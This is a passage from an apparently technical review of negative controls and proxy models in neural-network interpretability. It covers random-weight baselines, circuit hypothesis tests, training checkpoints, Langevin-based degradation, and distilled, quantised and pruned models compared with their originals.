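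Oddly, the random networks scored below 0.5, which the post gives as the level of guessing. A network that always gives the same answer to a balanced yes-or-no task has an F1 of 0.333, averaged over the two answers, so the random networks may have given nearly the same output whatever the swap. If so, DAS passed partly because a linear swap could hardly change this control's output. A BERT re-randomised at the scale of its trained weights might be a harder test.

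The post's other control avoids this problem because it keeps the trained network and changes the algorithm. IIA was 0.507 when the author shuffled the expected answers and 0.503 when random labels replaced the two variables. The map could not fit an arbitrary target even though its block held a third of the 768 coordinates. These algorithms were very wrong, as the author points out, and a plausible alternative would be harder to rule out.

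Linear maps have this problem too. An orthogonal matrix has 120 adjustable parameters for a layer of 16 neurons and 294,528 for a layer of 768. According to the post, Geiger and colleagues found that IIA on the equality task stayed near chance for small random networks but rose to 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps reached an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps themselves may learn some of the task.

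### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Restricting the map reduces one source of false findings, but a network can still have several explanations that fit equally well under simple rules. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens by training MLPs on Boolean functions, such as "A or B". The networks were small enough to let them list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also aligned causally with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that incompatible explanations turned up for random networks too.

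A network with two pathways shows how such ties arise. Its input *X* is 0 or 1, and it computes

*A* = *X*, *B* = *X*, *Y* = *A* or *B*

The output always equals the input. A circuit containing only *A* reproduces this perfectly if the researcher switches *B* off, and so does a circuit containing only *B*. The circuit with both components fits just as well. No amount of extra input data can break the tie, because *X* has only two values and all three circuits are right about both. The researcher has to set *A* or *B* by hand:

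| Input | Set by hand | Output of the network | {*A*} predicts | {*B*} predicts | {*A*, *B*} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *X* = 1 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 1 | *A* = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 1 | *B* = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *X* = 0 | *A* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *X* = 0 | *B* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each single-component circuit is wrong in two of the four interventions, while the circuit with both components is right in all four. Setting *A* and *B* to the same value together would not have distinguished the three circuits, because they all predict the result correctly. Swapping a whole layer sets *A* and *B* together in this way if both are in that layer.

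*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the allowed explanations, for instance to linear maps, when too many fit because the method is very flexible. When the network itself has several sufficient pathways, the paper recommends more targeted interventions. A random-weight control helps mainly with excess flexibility.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Another kind of control keeps the trained weights and replaces the circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, drew random circuits from the same network and compared them with published ones. They also devised three strict tests:

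- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is knocked out, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to those of the full model.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

They tested six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that translates a program directly into transformer weights, so these serve as positive controls. The other four were the circuits for the Mary sentence, continuing a repeated sequence (induction), completing Python documentation (docstring), and choosing a later year in phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" (greater-than).

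| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary sentence | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss a real departure.

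The published circuits did much better against random circuits. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits at a time and tested whether the published circuit reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than at least 90 per cent of all such circuits. To pass at their significance level of 0.05, it had to beat at least 96 of the 100. The circuits for the Mary sentence and for greater-than passed even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the model. These two circuits are clearly not arbitrary pieces of GPT-2 small, even though they fail all the strict tests.

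The minimality failures are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections from the circuit for the Mary sentence, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. But removing *A* from the circuit {*A*, *B*} in the two-pathway network also has no effect, even though *A* is part of the true mechanism. A connection that fails the test may therefore be irrelevant, or it may belong to a backup mechanism, and GPT-2 small is known to have backup name movers.

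Comparing a published circuit with random circuits also doesn't show whether training produced the mechanism. Only the published circuit was found by a search. Searching a random network for its most faithful circuit would very likely also find one more faithful than random circuits from that network. A fair comparison requires running the same search on many random networks, as in the Monte Carlo test for probes.

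### When the search builds the mechanism

An attribution method that highlights a bird in a random network's map has not given the network any ability to recognise birds. A search for circuits can go further, because selecting parts of a random network can produce one that works. *Subnetwork probing* makes this easy to see. As *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) explains, the method gives every weight a mask between 0 and 1 and trains the masks to minimise

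task loss of the masked network + *λ* · (expected number of non-zero masks)

At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1. The weights never change, but the choice of which to keep depends on the right answers. Even 20 weights allow more than a million possible choices.

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) tested subnetwork probing on language models with random weights and compared it with an ordinary probe that has one hidden layer. As a researcher would hope, the subnetwork probe was much less accurate than the ordinary probe at parsing sentences and recognising names of people and places on the random models, but more accurate on every task on the pretrained model. The subnetworks were spread evenly over the layers in a model with a reset encoder, but concentrated in particular layers in the pretrained model, with parts of speech first, then grammatical relations, then names.

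This evidence limits how much ability masks could create in those models, but other searches have created a great deal from random weights. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, cite earlier work that found subnetworks of untrained networks about as accurate as trained networks. In their own experiments, they froze all the layers of a two-layer transformer at their random initial weights, without removing any weights, and trained only the embeddings, including the position embeddings, and the unembedding. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs, where width is the length of the activation vector.

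| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a given marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The wide random transformers also used mechanisms known from fully trained models. On the marker task, a head in the first layer linked each value to the marker before it, and a head in the second layer linked the final marker to the required value, the same arrangement as in induction heads. On modular addition, the trained embeddings formed circles.

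Zhong and Andreas call their explanation *subspace selection*. A wide random network computes many different things in different low-dimensional parts of its activation space, and training the embeddings steers the inputs into a part where the random layers happen to do something useful. This fits the failure of most of the narrow networks, which have fewer such parts. It also implies a limit on what random layers can do, and when they trained random transformers to imitate other random transformers, the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32. Random layers were also poor at memorising arbitrary facts, storing about 0.4 bits per trainable parameter compared with 2.9 in a fully trained model.

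A method that reported induction heads in one of these transformers would be right, because the heads exist and the task depends on them, even though training never changed their weights. The mechanism came from combining random layers with embeddings optimised for the task. An alignment map around random layers can play a similar role to the trained embeddings, since *φ*⁻¹ can supply whatever activations make those layers useful.

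This complicates negative controls because, although re-randomising the weights removes the target mechanism, the search may then build a new one. The method's result can accurately describe the network together with whatever the search added, without showing what training produced in the intact model. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether fully trained transformers develop their mechanisms from those available at initialisation or use entirely different ones.

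Researchers can at least measure how much the search contributes by comparing the trained network with a random one. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with both networks equally well, while a linear map came close to perfect only on the trained one. The difference between the two networks' scores, using the same map trained for the same amount, is better evidence than either score alone, but it still depends on which map the researcher chooses. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear result because it follows the model's own performance, but they say they cannot justify this formally.

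## Networks damaged in steps

A researcher can damage a trained network a little at a time and run the interpretability method at every step. The results form a curve, which can show how much damage a finding survives, whereas comparing a trained network with a random one gives only two results. Vaintrob made a detailed case for damaging networks in steps in *Dmitry's Koan* (January 2025).

### A family of degraded models

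Vaintrob argues that people can interpret a network only at some level of precision. Counts of three- or four-word sequences account for almost all of the difference in loss between a random transformer and a large Llama model, one of Meta's open language models. Few people would call those counts an explanation of Llama. An exact account would have to include every training example the network memorised and whatever noise training left in the weights. A useful explanation falls somewhere between these levels of precision, but researchers rarely specify where.

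To make the level explicit, Vaintrob writes *M*_c for the model at setting *c* of the dial from random (0) to intact (1). Values of *c* above 1 stand for better models that the researcher may be unable to build. Models with nearby values of *c* should have similar weights and circuits. To run an experiment at a chosen loss *L*, higher than that of *M*₁ and lower than that of *M*₀, the researcher would:

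1. Measure the loss *L*_c of the degraded models as a function of *c*.
2. Find the value of *c* at which *L*_c equals *L*.
3. Run the interpretability experiment on the model with that value.

The researcher still has to choose *L*. Vaintrob suggests using the distance in loss between the intact model and a much better one. If the intact model has a loss of 3.2 and the best available model has 2.4 on the same text, the distance is 0.8, so the experiment would use a copy degraded to 4.0. Behaviours that survive this much damage would count as general, and those that disappear as closer to memorisation.

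Not every experiment needs this. Vaintrob thinks it is fine to study the Mary sentence in the intact model alone, because the claim concerns one narrow behaviour. The level of precision matters more when researchers claim to have described something completely. His example is a study that copied activations from one phrase into another. After copying in late layers, the model continued with information from the first phrase's context, but after copying in early layers, it corrected the error. In the intact model, some use of context almost certainly happens later, so it would be wrong to conclude that all of it happens early and that late layers only process the result. That conclusion might be true of a suitably degraded model.

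### Sampling weights near the trained ones

Of the many ways to build such a family, Vaintrob prefers Langevin sampling, and he calls the result *natural degradation*. Ideally, the researcher would pick at random from all the sets of weights that lie near the trained ones and have the chosen loss. Nobody could list them all, but the sampler can approximate the choice. Edmund Lau and colleagues tested it on neural networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), for a different purpose, and it works roughly as follows:

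1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a batch of data and take a small step that lowers the loss.
3. Move the weights slightly back towards their trained values, so that they stay in the neighbourhood.
4. Add a small random number to every weight.
5. Repeat many times, and discard the early rounds, in which the weights are still too close to where they started.

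In symbols, one round is

new *w* = *w* − (*ε*/2) · [*β* · (gradient of the loss at *w*) + *γ* · (*w* − *w*_trained)] + √*ε* · noise

where *ε* is the step size, *γ* sets the strength of the pull towards the trained weights, and *β* sets how much the loss counts against the noise. A lower *β* gives a higher loss, so the researcher adjusts *β* until the loss reaches *L*. Vaintrob puts the cost somewhere between fine-tuning a model and retraining it.

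A short calculation, with invented numbers, shows why Vaintrob expects this procedure to keep general circuits and lose memorised detail. If the sampler runs for long enough, it visits each set of weights in proportion to *e*^(−*β* · loss), leaving aside the pull towards the trained weights. Suppose that a circuit lowers the average loss by Δ, and that for every nearby set of weights in which the circuit works there are *N* in which it does not. The sampler will then usually keep the circuit if

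*β* · Δ > ln *N*

The right-hand side measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the circuit to work. If only one set of weights in a million works, ln *N* is about 13.8. With *β* at 10,000, a general circuit that lowers the average loss by 0.01 has *β* · Δ = 100 and survives. A circuit that memorises one of a million training examples, and lowers the loss on that example by 5, lowers the average by only 0.000005, so it has *β* · Δ = 0.05 and disappears. If the researcher lowers *β* to 1,000, the general circuit has *β* · Δ = 10 and disappears too, as Vaintrob expects at a high enough loss.

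A weakness of this method is that it can discard a general circuit that is rarely useful, because a circuit's survival depends on how much it lowers the average loss. If a circuit helps with one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss there by 2, then Δ is 0.0002 and *β* · Δ is 2, so the sampler would discard it. The circuit for the Mary sentence could be one of these, since most text does not require the model to choose between two names.

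The calculation also assumes that the sampler visits every region in the right proportion. *From Global to Local* (2025) reviews the theory and finds this unlikely for neural networks, whose weights can often change in many directions without affecting the loss. Existing proofs that the sampler eventually reaches the right distribution depend on assumptions that probably do not hold for such networks. In practice, the sampler's settings matter a lot. Some runs in *The Local Learning Coefficient* failed because the weights "blew up". In a small artificial network, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) found that a badly chosen step size could let the sampler drop into a different solution with a lower loss. A smaller step size helps but requires more steps.

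A sampler that has moved to another solution no longer produces a degraded version of the intact model, and even a well-behaved sampler may drift in this way. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows mathematically that, among weights with the lowest possible loss, the sampler is drawn towards regions where more directions are free, and suggests that this may help explain why it finds solutions that generalise. This supports Vaintrob's intuition about general circuits, but it also means that the sampler is biased towards some solutions over the one it started from. The result does not cover weights with a raised loss, which a degradation experiment needs.

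### When the intervention stops doing harm

In *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*, Vaintrob rules out an accidental patchwork of circuits if, at some level of damage, the intervention still has its original effect but no longer lowers the network's performance much. The degraded network would then have little left for the intervention to disrupt, apart from the circuit itself.

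The invented results below would meet the criterion.

| Network | Loss without the intervention | Extra loss from the intervention | Effect, relative to the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.2 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Slightly degraded | 3.5 | 0.30 | 95% |
| Moderately degraded | 4.0 | 0.03 | 90% |
| Heavily degraded | 6.0 | 0.01 | 15% |
| Random | 10.8 | 0.00 | 0% |

The third row is the successful one. The extra loss in that row would be weak evidence by itself, because a network that predicts badly has little performance to lose, and a random network shows about zero extra loss whatever the intervention does. The comparison therefore also needs the last row, the random network, although Vaintrob's criterion does not mention it. If the effect were still 90 per cent there, as it could be with the flexible alignment maps that found an algorithm in untrained models, then finding the effect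 at a loss of 4.0 would not be evidence of a learned circuit.

The criterion also depends on the proxy assumption that a good degradation keeps some of the original circuits and adds few new ones. Langevin sampling may violate this assumption because half of each round is ordinary training. Plain noise can only disturb existing circuits, but gradient steps can repair a damaged circuit or strengthen a substitute, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. As with pruned networks, a researcher can use a second method to check whether the same heads still perform the same functions.

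Vaintrob himself is not sure that loss is a good measure of precision, or that the distance to a much better model is the right amount of damage. Fine-tuning changes a model's loss unpredictably, so the scale is hard to apply to the chat models that most people use. Making the largest logits larger could also lower some models' loss without changing their stored knowledge. He thinks better scales probably exist, perhaps based on the size of circuits.

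The essay proposes several experiments, including rerunning the study of early and late layers on degraded models and measuring how much generality fine-tuning destroys. No published study appears to have run them. The argument for natural degradation is plausible, but nobody has shown on a network with a known circuit that the sampler keeps the circuit and removes the memorised detail around it.

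### Checkpoints in both roles

Vaintrob also mentions earlier training checkpoints as possible degradations, which would make them stand-in proxies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists partially trained checkpoints among its null models, which would make them negative controls. The two suggestions are compatible, because whether a checkpoint has the target mechanism depends on the mechanism and the training step.

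Researchers can look this up in the Pythia models. Each has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced at first and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits at these checkpoints in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Most of the models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned to complete the Mary sentence. So for that sentence, a checkpoint from step 500 is a reasonable negative control, while one from step 10,000 could be a proxy.

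Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model performs poorly, are generally not meaningful. They search for the smallest circuit that recovers at least 80 per cent of the whole model's performance. If the model's logit difference is 0.05, a circuit needs to reach only 0.04, which almost any small set of attention heads might do by chance. Researchers who use an early checkpoint as a control should therefore compare the absolute size of the effect in the checkpoint and the trained model.

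Later checkpoints also differ from the final network in more than strength. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. To check whether the procedure had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured each of its steps separately. For example, they disabled the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers and divided the effect by that of disabling everything that feeds into the name movers. These shares were generally above 50 per cent and stayed stable for the rest of training. The procedure therefore stayed the same when the heads carrying it out changed, at least on this simple task and in this family of models. They tested only checkpoints where every type of head was already present, so the results do not show how the procedure first formed.

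*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows a different behaviour in more detail. The task was to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The models were Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M that started from different random weights. At step 512, every model still favoured the singular verb whatever the subject. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B got 99.0 per cent of the sentence pairs right, compared with 94.8 per cent at the end of training. This early checkpoint is not degraded on this task, although it had been trained on less than 2 per cent of the training text.

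The mechanism kept changing after the accuracy had settled. Early in training, two heads in Pythia-1B's last layer, layer 15, carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000 the most important head was head 7 in layer 13, and it remained so until the end of training. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000. Yao and colleagues also counted how many neurons at the subject were needed to control at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. The number mostly fell during the first half of training, though not steadily. In two of the ten smaller models it jumped back up at the steps where the training loss had spiked, so the spikes may have undone some of the consolidation.

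The same checkpoint can therefore serve as a proxy for one claim and as a control for another:

| Claim about Pythia-1B | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a mechanism for matching verbs to subjects | Probably a control | Proxy | Proxy |
| Head 7 of layer 13 carries most of the information | Probably a control | Control | Proxy |

Step 512 is probably a control, but a weak mechanism might not show up in the accuracy score. A model with a strong bias towards "is" gets every pair wrong even if a plural subject makes "are" slightly more likely. The preference for the right verb, averaged over both sentences of each pair, is a better check because the bias cancels out.

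Other studies show why neither accuracy nor attention patterns are enough to determine which circuits a checkpoint contains. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), the accuracy of small models rose smoothly during training, even as a new circuit formed at about step 30,000. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, compared what heads attend to with what happens when they are disabled. At step 512 of Pythia-1B, the heads that would become previous-token heads already attended strongly to the previous token, scoring 74 against a classification threshold of 30, but disabling them did not hurt the model's predictions. A method that identifies heads by their attention patterns would correctly report the pattern at this checkpoint but wrongly suggest that the model relied on it.

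The opposite happened in OLMo 1B, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI. At step 1,000, the heads that would later attend to the first token of the text did not yet do so, but disabling them lowered accuracy far more than disabling random heads did. Xu describes this as function coming before form. The evidence for that reading is weaker, because Xu chose the heads by their role at the end of training. They already mattered at step 1,000, but they may have had a different function then. Xu also used only five random sets of heads for each comparison, which gives a rough idea of how much such results vary.

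Researchers also cannot apply a step number from one model to another. By Xu's attention measure, heads that attend to the first token appeared after about 25 times as many tokens in the two Allen Institute models as in Pythia. Anyone who uses a checkpoint therefore has to establish what that network had learned by then. In the report-rate equation, evidence of what the network had learned moves *r* towards 0 or 1.

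Vaintrob's suspicion that checkpoints keep the wrong things also has some support. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained a single dictionary on activations from several Pythia-1B checkpoints to follow each latent through training. Early latents tended to respond to particular tokens, and more abstract grammatical ones emerged later, even after accuracy had stopped rising. Going back in training would therefore remove the abstract latents first, whereas natural degradation is supposed to remove them last.

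### Reading a curve of output against damage

Adding noise is the simplest way to produce a smooth series of degraded networks. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses multiplicative noise to imitate the language problems that follow brain damage. It multiplies each weight by 1 + *σz*, where *z* is a fresh random number with mean 0 and *σ* sets the amount of damage. Large weights change more than small ones, and weights of zero stay at zero. The paper uses noise rather than setting activations to zero because zeroing tends to make the model fail all at once, with no gradual decline to measure. One limitation acknowledged in the paper is that another kind of damage might produce a different pattern of errors.

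The end points of a curve give it a scale. In *SAEBench* (2025), a probe on the activations of Pythia-1B reached 94 per cent accuracy when the model was trained and 84 per cent when it was random. A degraded copy with an accuracy of 89 per cent may look nearly intact, but it has lost half of what training added. A researcher can express this as

share kept = (score of the degraded network − score of the random one) / (score of the intact network − score of the random one)

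which here is (89 − 84) / (94 − 84), or 0.5. The formula is of little use when the two end points are close together, because ordinary variation between runs then produces large swings in the share.

A flat curve is the easiest to interpret. If a method's output stays the same even for a random network, it does not depend on what the network learned. A curve that falls as the network gets worse is harder to interpret, because damage lowers almost every score, and two scores can fall together without measuring the same thing. The points where the two curves diverge are more informative. In the top-down test of linear alignment maps on BERT, for example, interchange intervention accuracy rightly stayed well above its level for a random network after the task score had collapsed. A researcher who expected the two to fall together would have underrated the method.

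A stronger design damages the network in two different ways and compares copies with the same loss. Suppose a noisy copy and an early checkpoint both have a loss of 4.0, but activation patching finds working name movers only in the noisy copy. A method that detects name movers should score high on the noisy copy and low on the checkpoint, while a method that only tracks the network's overall performance would score about the same on both. With only one kind of damage, the two methods could produce identical curves.

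The same results can show a sudden collapse when plotted against the amount of noise and a gentle slope when plotted against the loss. Equal increases in loss also remove very different amounts of ability. If simple word counts already account for most of the difference in loss between a random network and a trained one, as Vaintrob says, then nearly all the mechanisms that interest researchers disappear within a small increase in loss from the intact model, and most measurements should fall in that range.

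Averaging can also hide when the maps changed. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of attribution maps for time series, randomises a network layer by layer and averages the similarity of the maps over all the layers. A method with similarity scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 then gets the same result as one that scores 0.5 throughout, although the first method's maps changed completely at the third layer randomised, while the second's changed at the first and then stayed the same.

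Averaging over copies causes a similar problem. If a researcher makes 20 noisy copies at each noise level and the average circuit score falls steadily from 1 to 0, the circuit may have faded gradually in every copy, or it may have stayed whole in some copies and vanished from others, with fewer whole ones as the noise grew. At an average of 0.5, the researcher has 20 half-working circuits in the first case. In the second, there are 10 good proxies and 10 good controls, provided that some independent test can tell the proxies from the controls. Plotting each copy as a separate point shows which case it is.

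## Compressed and smaller models compared with the originals

Engineers who compress a model usually still have the original, so researchers can analyse both networks and check the proxy assumption directly. Two networks can agree at three levels:

- *Same outputs*: they give the same answers, or do a task equally well.
- *Same components*: matched parts behave alike. For example, two heads attend to the same words, or a latent is active on the same tokens in both networks.
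- *Same response to intervention*: disabling or patching matched parts changes both networks' answers in the same way.

Two models can match in their attention heads, procedure or output without matching in the others. The pruned GPT-2 that kept all 26 heads of the circuit for the Mary sentence still gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. In Pythia's training checkpoints, the procedure stayed the same while the heads that carried it out changed. A mechanism is an account of what causes the output, so the best evidence that a proxy shares the original's mechanism is that both models respond the same way to interventions, but few studies have tested this.

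### GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2, on the Mary sentence and the greater-than task of choosing a later year. On a set of simple stories, DistilGPT-2 had a perplexity of 17.6, compared with 11.5 for GPT-2.

They used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) to decide which layers to compare. CKA measures how similar each pair of texts is in each network's activations, then checks how well the two sets of similarities agree. A score of 1 means that both networks arrange the texts in the same way, even if their activations use different coordinates. The student's last layer, layer 5, scored 0.31 against GPT-2's layer 5 but 0.79 against GPT-2's last layer. The student therefore seems to compress GPT-2's whole computation into fewer layers rather than repeat its lower half.

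The two tasks came out very differently.

| Level | Mary sentence | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | No: 35.2% correct, against 94.8% for GPT-2 | Mostly: 87.3% correct, against 94.0% |
| Same components | No head with a name mover's preference for the right name | A head in layer 4 attends almost exactly like GPT-2's comparison head in layer 9 |
| Same response to intervention | Patching seven early heads had little effect | Two early heads had similar effects in both models; nobody tested the comparison head |

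On the Mary sentence, DistilGPT-2 scores below the 50 per cent that guessing between the two names would give, so it systematically prefers the wrong one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour whichever name it has seen more often, but they did not test this. They also searched DistilGPT-2 for attention heads that replace GPT-2's name movers. One candidate's attention pattern had a correlation of 0.78 with a name mover's, but no candidate picked out the right name as a name mover does. Heads with similar attention patterns can therefore differ in function.

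The student's failure at this task is much better evidence than the patching result that the mechanism does not work in the student. In the patching experiment, the researchers treated the circuit heads above layer 5 as absent from the student and patched the other seven. But the CKA scores show that layer numbers are a poor guide to which parts of the two models correspond. Head 0 of layer 3, for example, detects repeated names in GPT-2 but may do something entirely different in the student.

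On the greater-than task, the student gave later years a total probability of 0.750, compared with GPT-2's 0.855. The attention patterns of the student's head 1 in layer 4 and GPT-2's head 1 in layer 9 had an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively remapping the comparison head. A simpler explanation may be that the student's layer 4 began as a copy of GPT-2's layer 9, since the student started from every other layer of GPT-2. The head would then have been there from the start. Both heads are also number 1 of the 12 in their layers, which is more likely if the layer was copied than if the head moved.

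Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives distillation if its critical steps fit within the student's depth. They acknowledge that two circuits in one pair of models cannot establish this. Depth may not be the whole reason, because the longest route through the circuit for the Mary sentence has about four successive steps, which should fit in six layers.

### Quantised models

Most evidence about quantisation concerns latents and attribution maps. Duan ran the same SAE on the activations of a full-precision model and its quantised copies, using identical text. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its activations in the two models correlated above 0.9.

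| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: latents surviving | Gemma 2 2B: change in perplexity | Gemma 2 2B: latents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1% | 98% | +3% | 99% |
| 7 | +2% | 86% | −6% | 81% |
| 6 | +15% | 62% | +4% | 51% |
| 5 | +71% | 38% | +18% | 28% |
| 4 | +371% | 15% | +46% | 12% |

At 6 bits, Gemma's perplexity hardly changed, but about half of its latents fell below the threshold. Most of the lost latents were blurred rather than destroyed, since none of Gemma's had a correlation below 0.5 at this precision. The survival rate also depends on the threshold. At 6 bits, 80 per cent of Pythia's latents survived with a threshold of 0.8, and 44 per cent with a threshold of 0.95.

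Perplexity was a doubtful measure in this experiment. The full-precision Gemma scored 459 on Wikipedia text in the main evaluation and 46 in a second one that gave it more context. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, scored 33 on text from the same collection in the distillation study. The evaluations differ in several ways, but the conditions were evidently poor for Gemma, and a 6 per cent improvement from rounding its weights may not carry over to normal use. This problem with perplexity does not affect the finding that latents were lost. Duan compared outputs and components, and names interventions as the next step.

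*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared attribution maps for image classifiers before and after quantisation. It tested five convolutional networks on two simple tasks, such as telling pizza from steak. The maps were made with GradCAM and with LIME, which alters parts of the image at random and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the correlation between the old and new maps depended heavily on the network.

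| Network | GradCAM, 8 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Rabbi and colleagues also measured the overlap between the top fifths of two maps, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two random fifths of an image would share 4 per cent of it and cover 36 per cent, for a score of 0.11. EfficientNet's LIME maps scored 0.14 at 8 bits and 0.13 at 4 bits, so they overlapped with the original model's maps only slightly more than random ones would.

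Even so, the maps were about equally good at finding regions that affected their own networks' confidence. The maps could differ because EfficientNet came to rely on different parts of the picture, or because LIME's random sampling gives a different map each time. Running LIME twice on the full-precision network would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling.

On images that only the quantised network got wrong, the two networks' GradCAM maps were negatively correlated on average. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that these errors come with a shift to different visual evidence. However, if each map explains the class its own network chose, one map shows the evidence for pizza, for example, and the other the evidence for steak, and those maps would probably differ even if they came from the same network. The study compares the networks' outputs and the image regions they depend on,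 but does not intervene on the networks' internals.

Two studies of quantised language models evaluate only the models' outputs. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that attributions became less faithful on average after quantisation, especially in smaller models. The models produced these attributions when prompted to explain their own answers, so the attributions are outputs too. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) uses ideas from circuit research to choose a few weights to keep at 16 bits while reducing the rest to 2 or 3. It reports nearly doubled scores on school maths problems at 2 bits, which suggests that the protected weights matter but does not show that they still form the same circuit.

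There is little direct evidence about how quantisation affects circuits. None of these studies patches or disables matching heads in a full-precision language model and its quantised copy, although quantisation leaves the heads in the same positions and the experiment would be fairly easy.

### Pruned models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared three small language models with pruned copies. They pruned either by removing the smallest weights or by using Wanda, which also considers how large each weight's inputs usually are. They then trained a new SAE on each copy. They counted a latent as surviving if its direction in the original model's SAE and a direction in the copy's SAE were each other's closest match and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

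| Model | Weights removed | Method | Perplexity before and after | Latents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | Smallest weights | 64, then 333 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | Wanda | 64, then 822 | 67% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | Smallest weights | 410, then 2,359 | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | Wanda | 410, then 489 | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | Smallest weights | 18, then 2,583 | 51% |
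| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | Wanda | 18, then 53 | 71% |

Wanda preserved more latents in every pair. In Gemma 3 it also harmed the predictions more, so comparing outputs and comparing components lead to opposite conclusions about which copy is closer to the original. Reusing an old SAE can also be misleading. A public SAE for Gemma 3 left only 2.4 per cent of the variance unexplained in a half-pruned copy, compared with 1.1 per cent in the intact model, even though the copy had a perplexity of about 34,000 and could barely predict text.

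The survival rates of 50 to 80 per cent are hard to interpret because the SAEs for the original and pruned models had the same random start, which probably accounts for much of the agreement. Borobia and colleagues argue that the rates must reflect what pruning preserved, because two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts shared fewer than 4 per cent of their latents. A better baseline would be two SAEs trained from the same start on almost identical activations.

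*How Small Can We Go?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on GPT-2. Only 70.5 per cent of the latents survived when the SAE was retrained with one activation value in a million changed by the smallest possible step. The models and training differ, so the figure cannot be applied directly to the pruned models. Still, it shows that even a nearly unchanged model may fall short of 100 per cent, so a survival rate of 67 per cent could mean very little damage.

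The SAEs' shared initialization may also affect the study's most surprising finding, that rarely active latents survive best. When the smallest 30 per cent of Gemma 3's weights were removed, 76 per cent of the rarest fifth of latents survived, but only 15 per cent of the most frequent fifth did. A rarely active latent gets few updates while the SAE trains, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs, whatever happened to the model. Duan kept one SAE fixed, which avoids this problem, and also found that frequent latents were more vulnerable, so at least part of the pattern is probably real.

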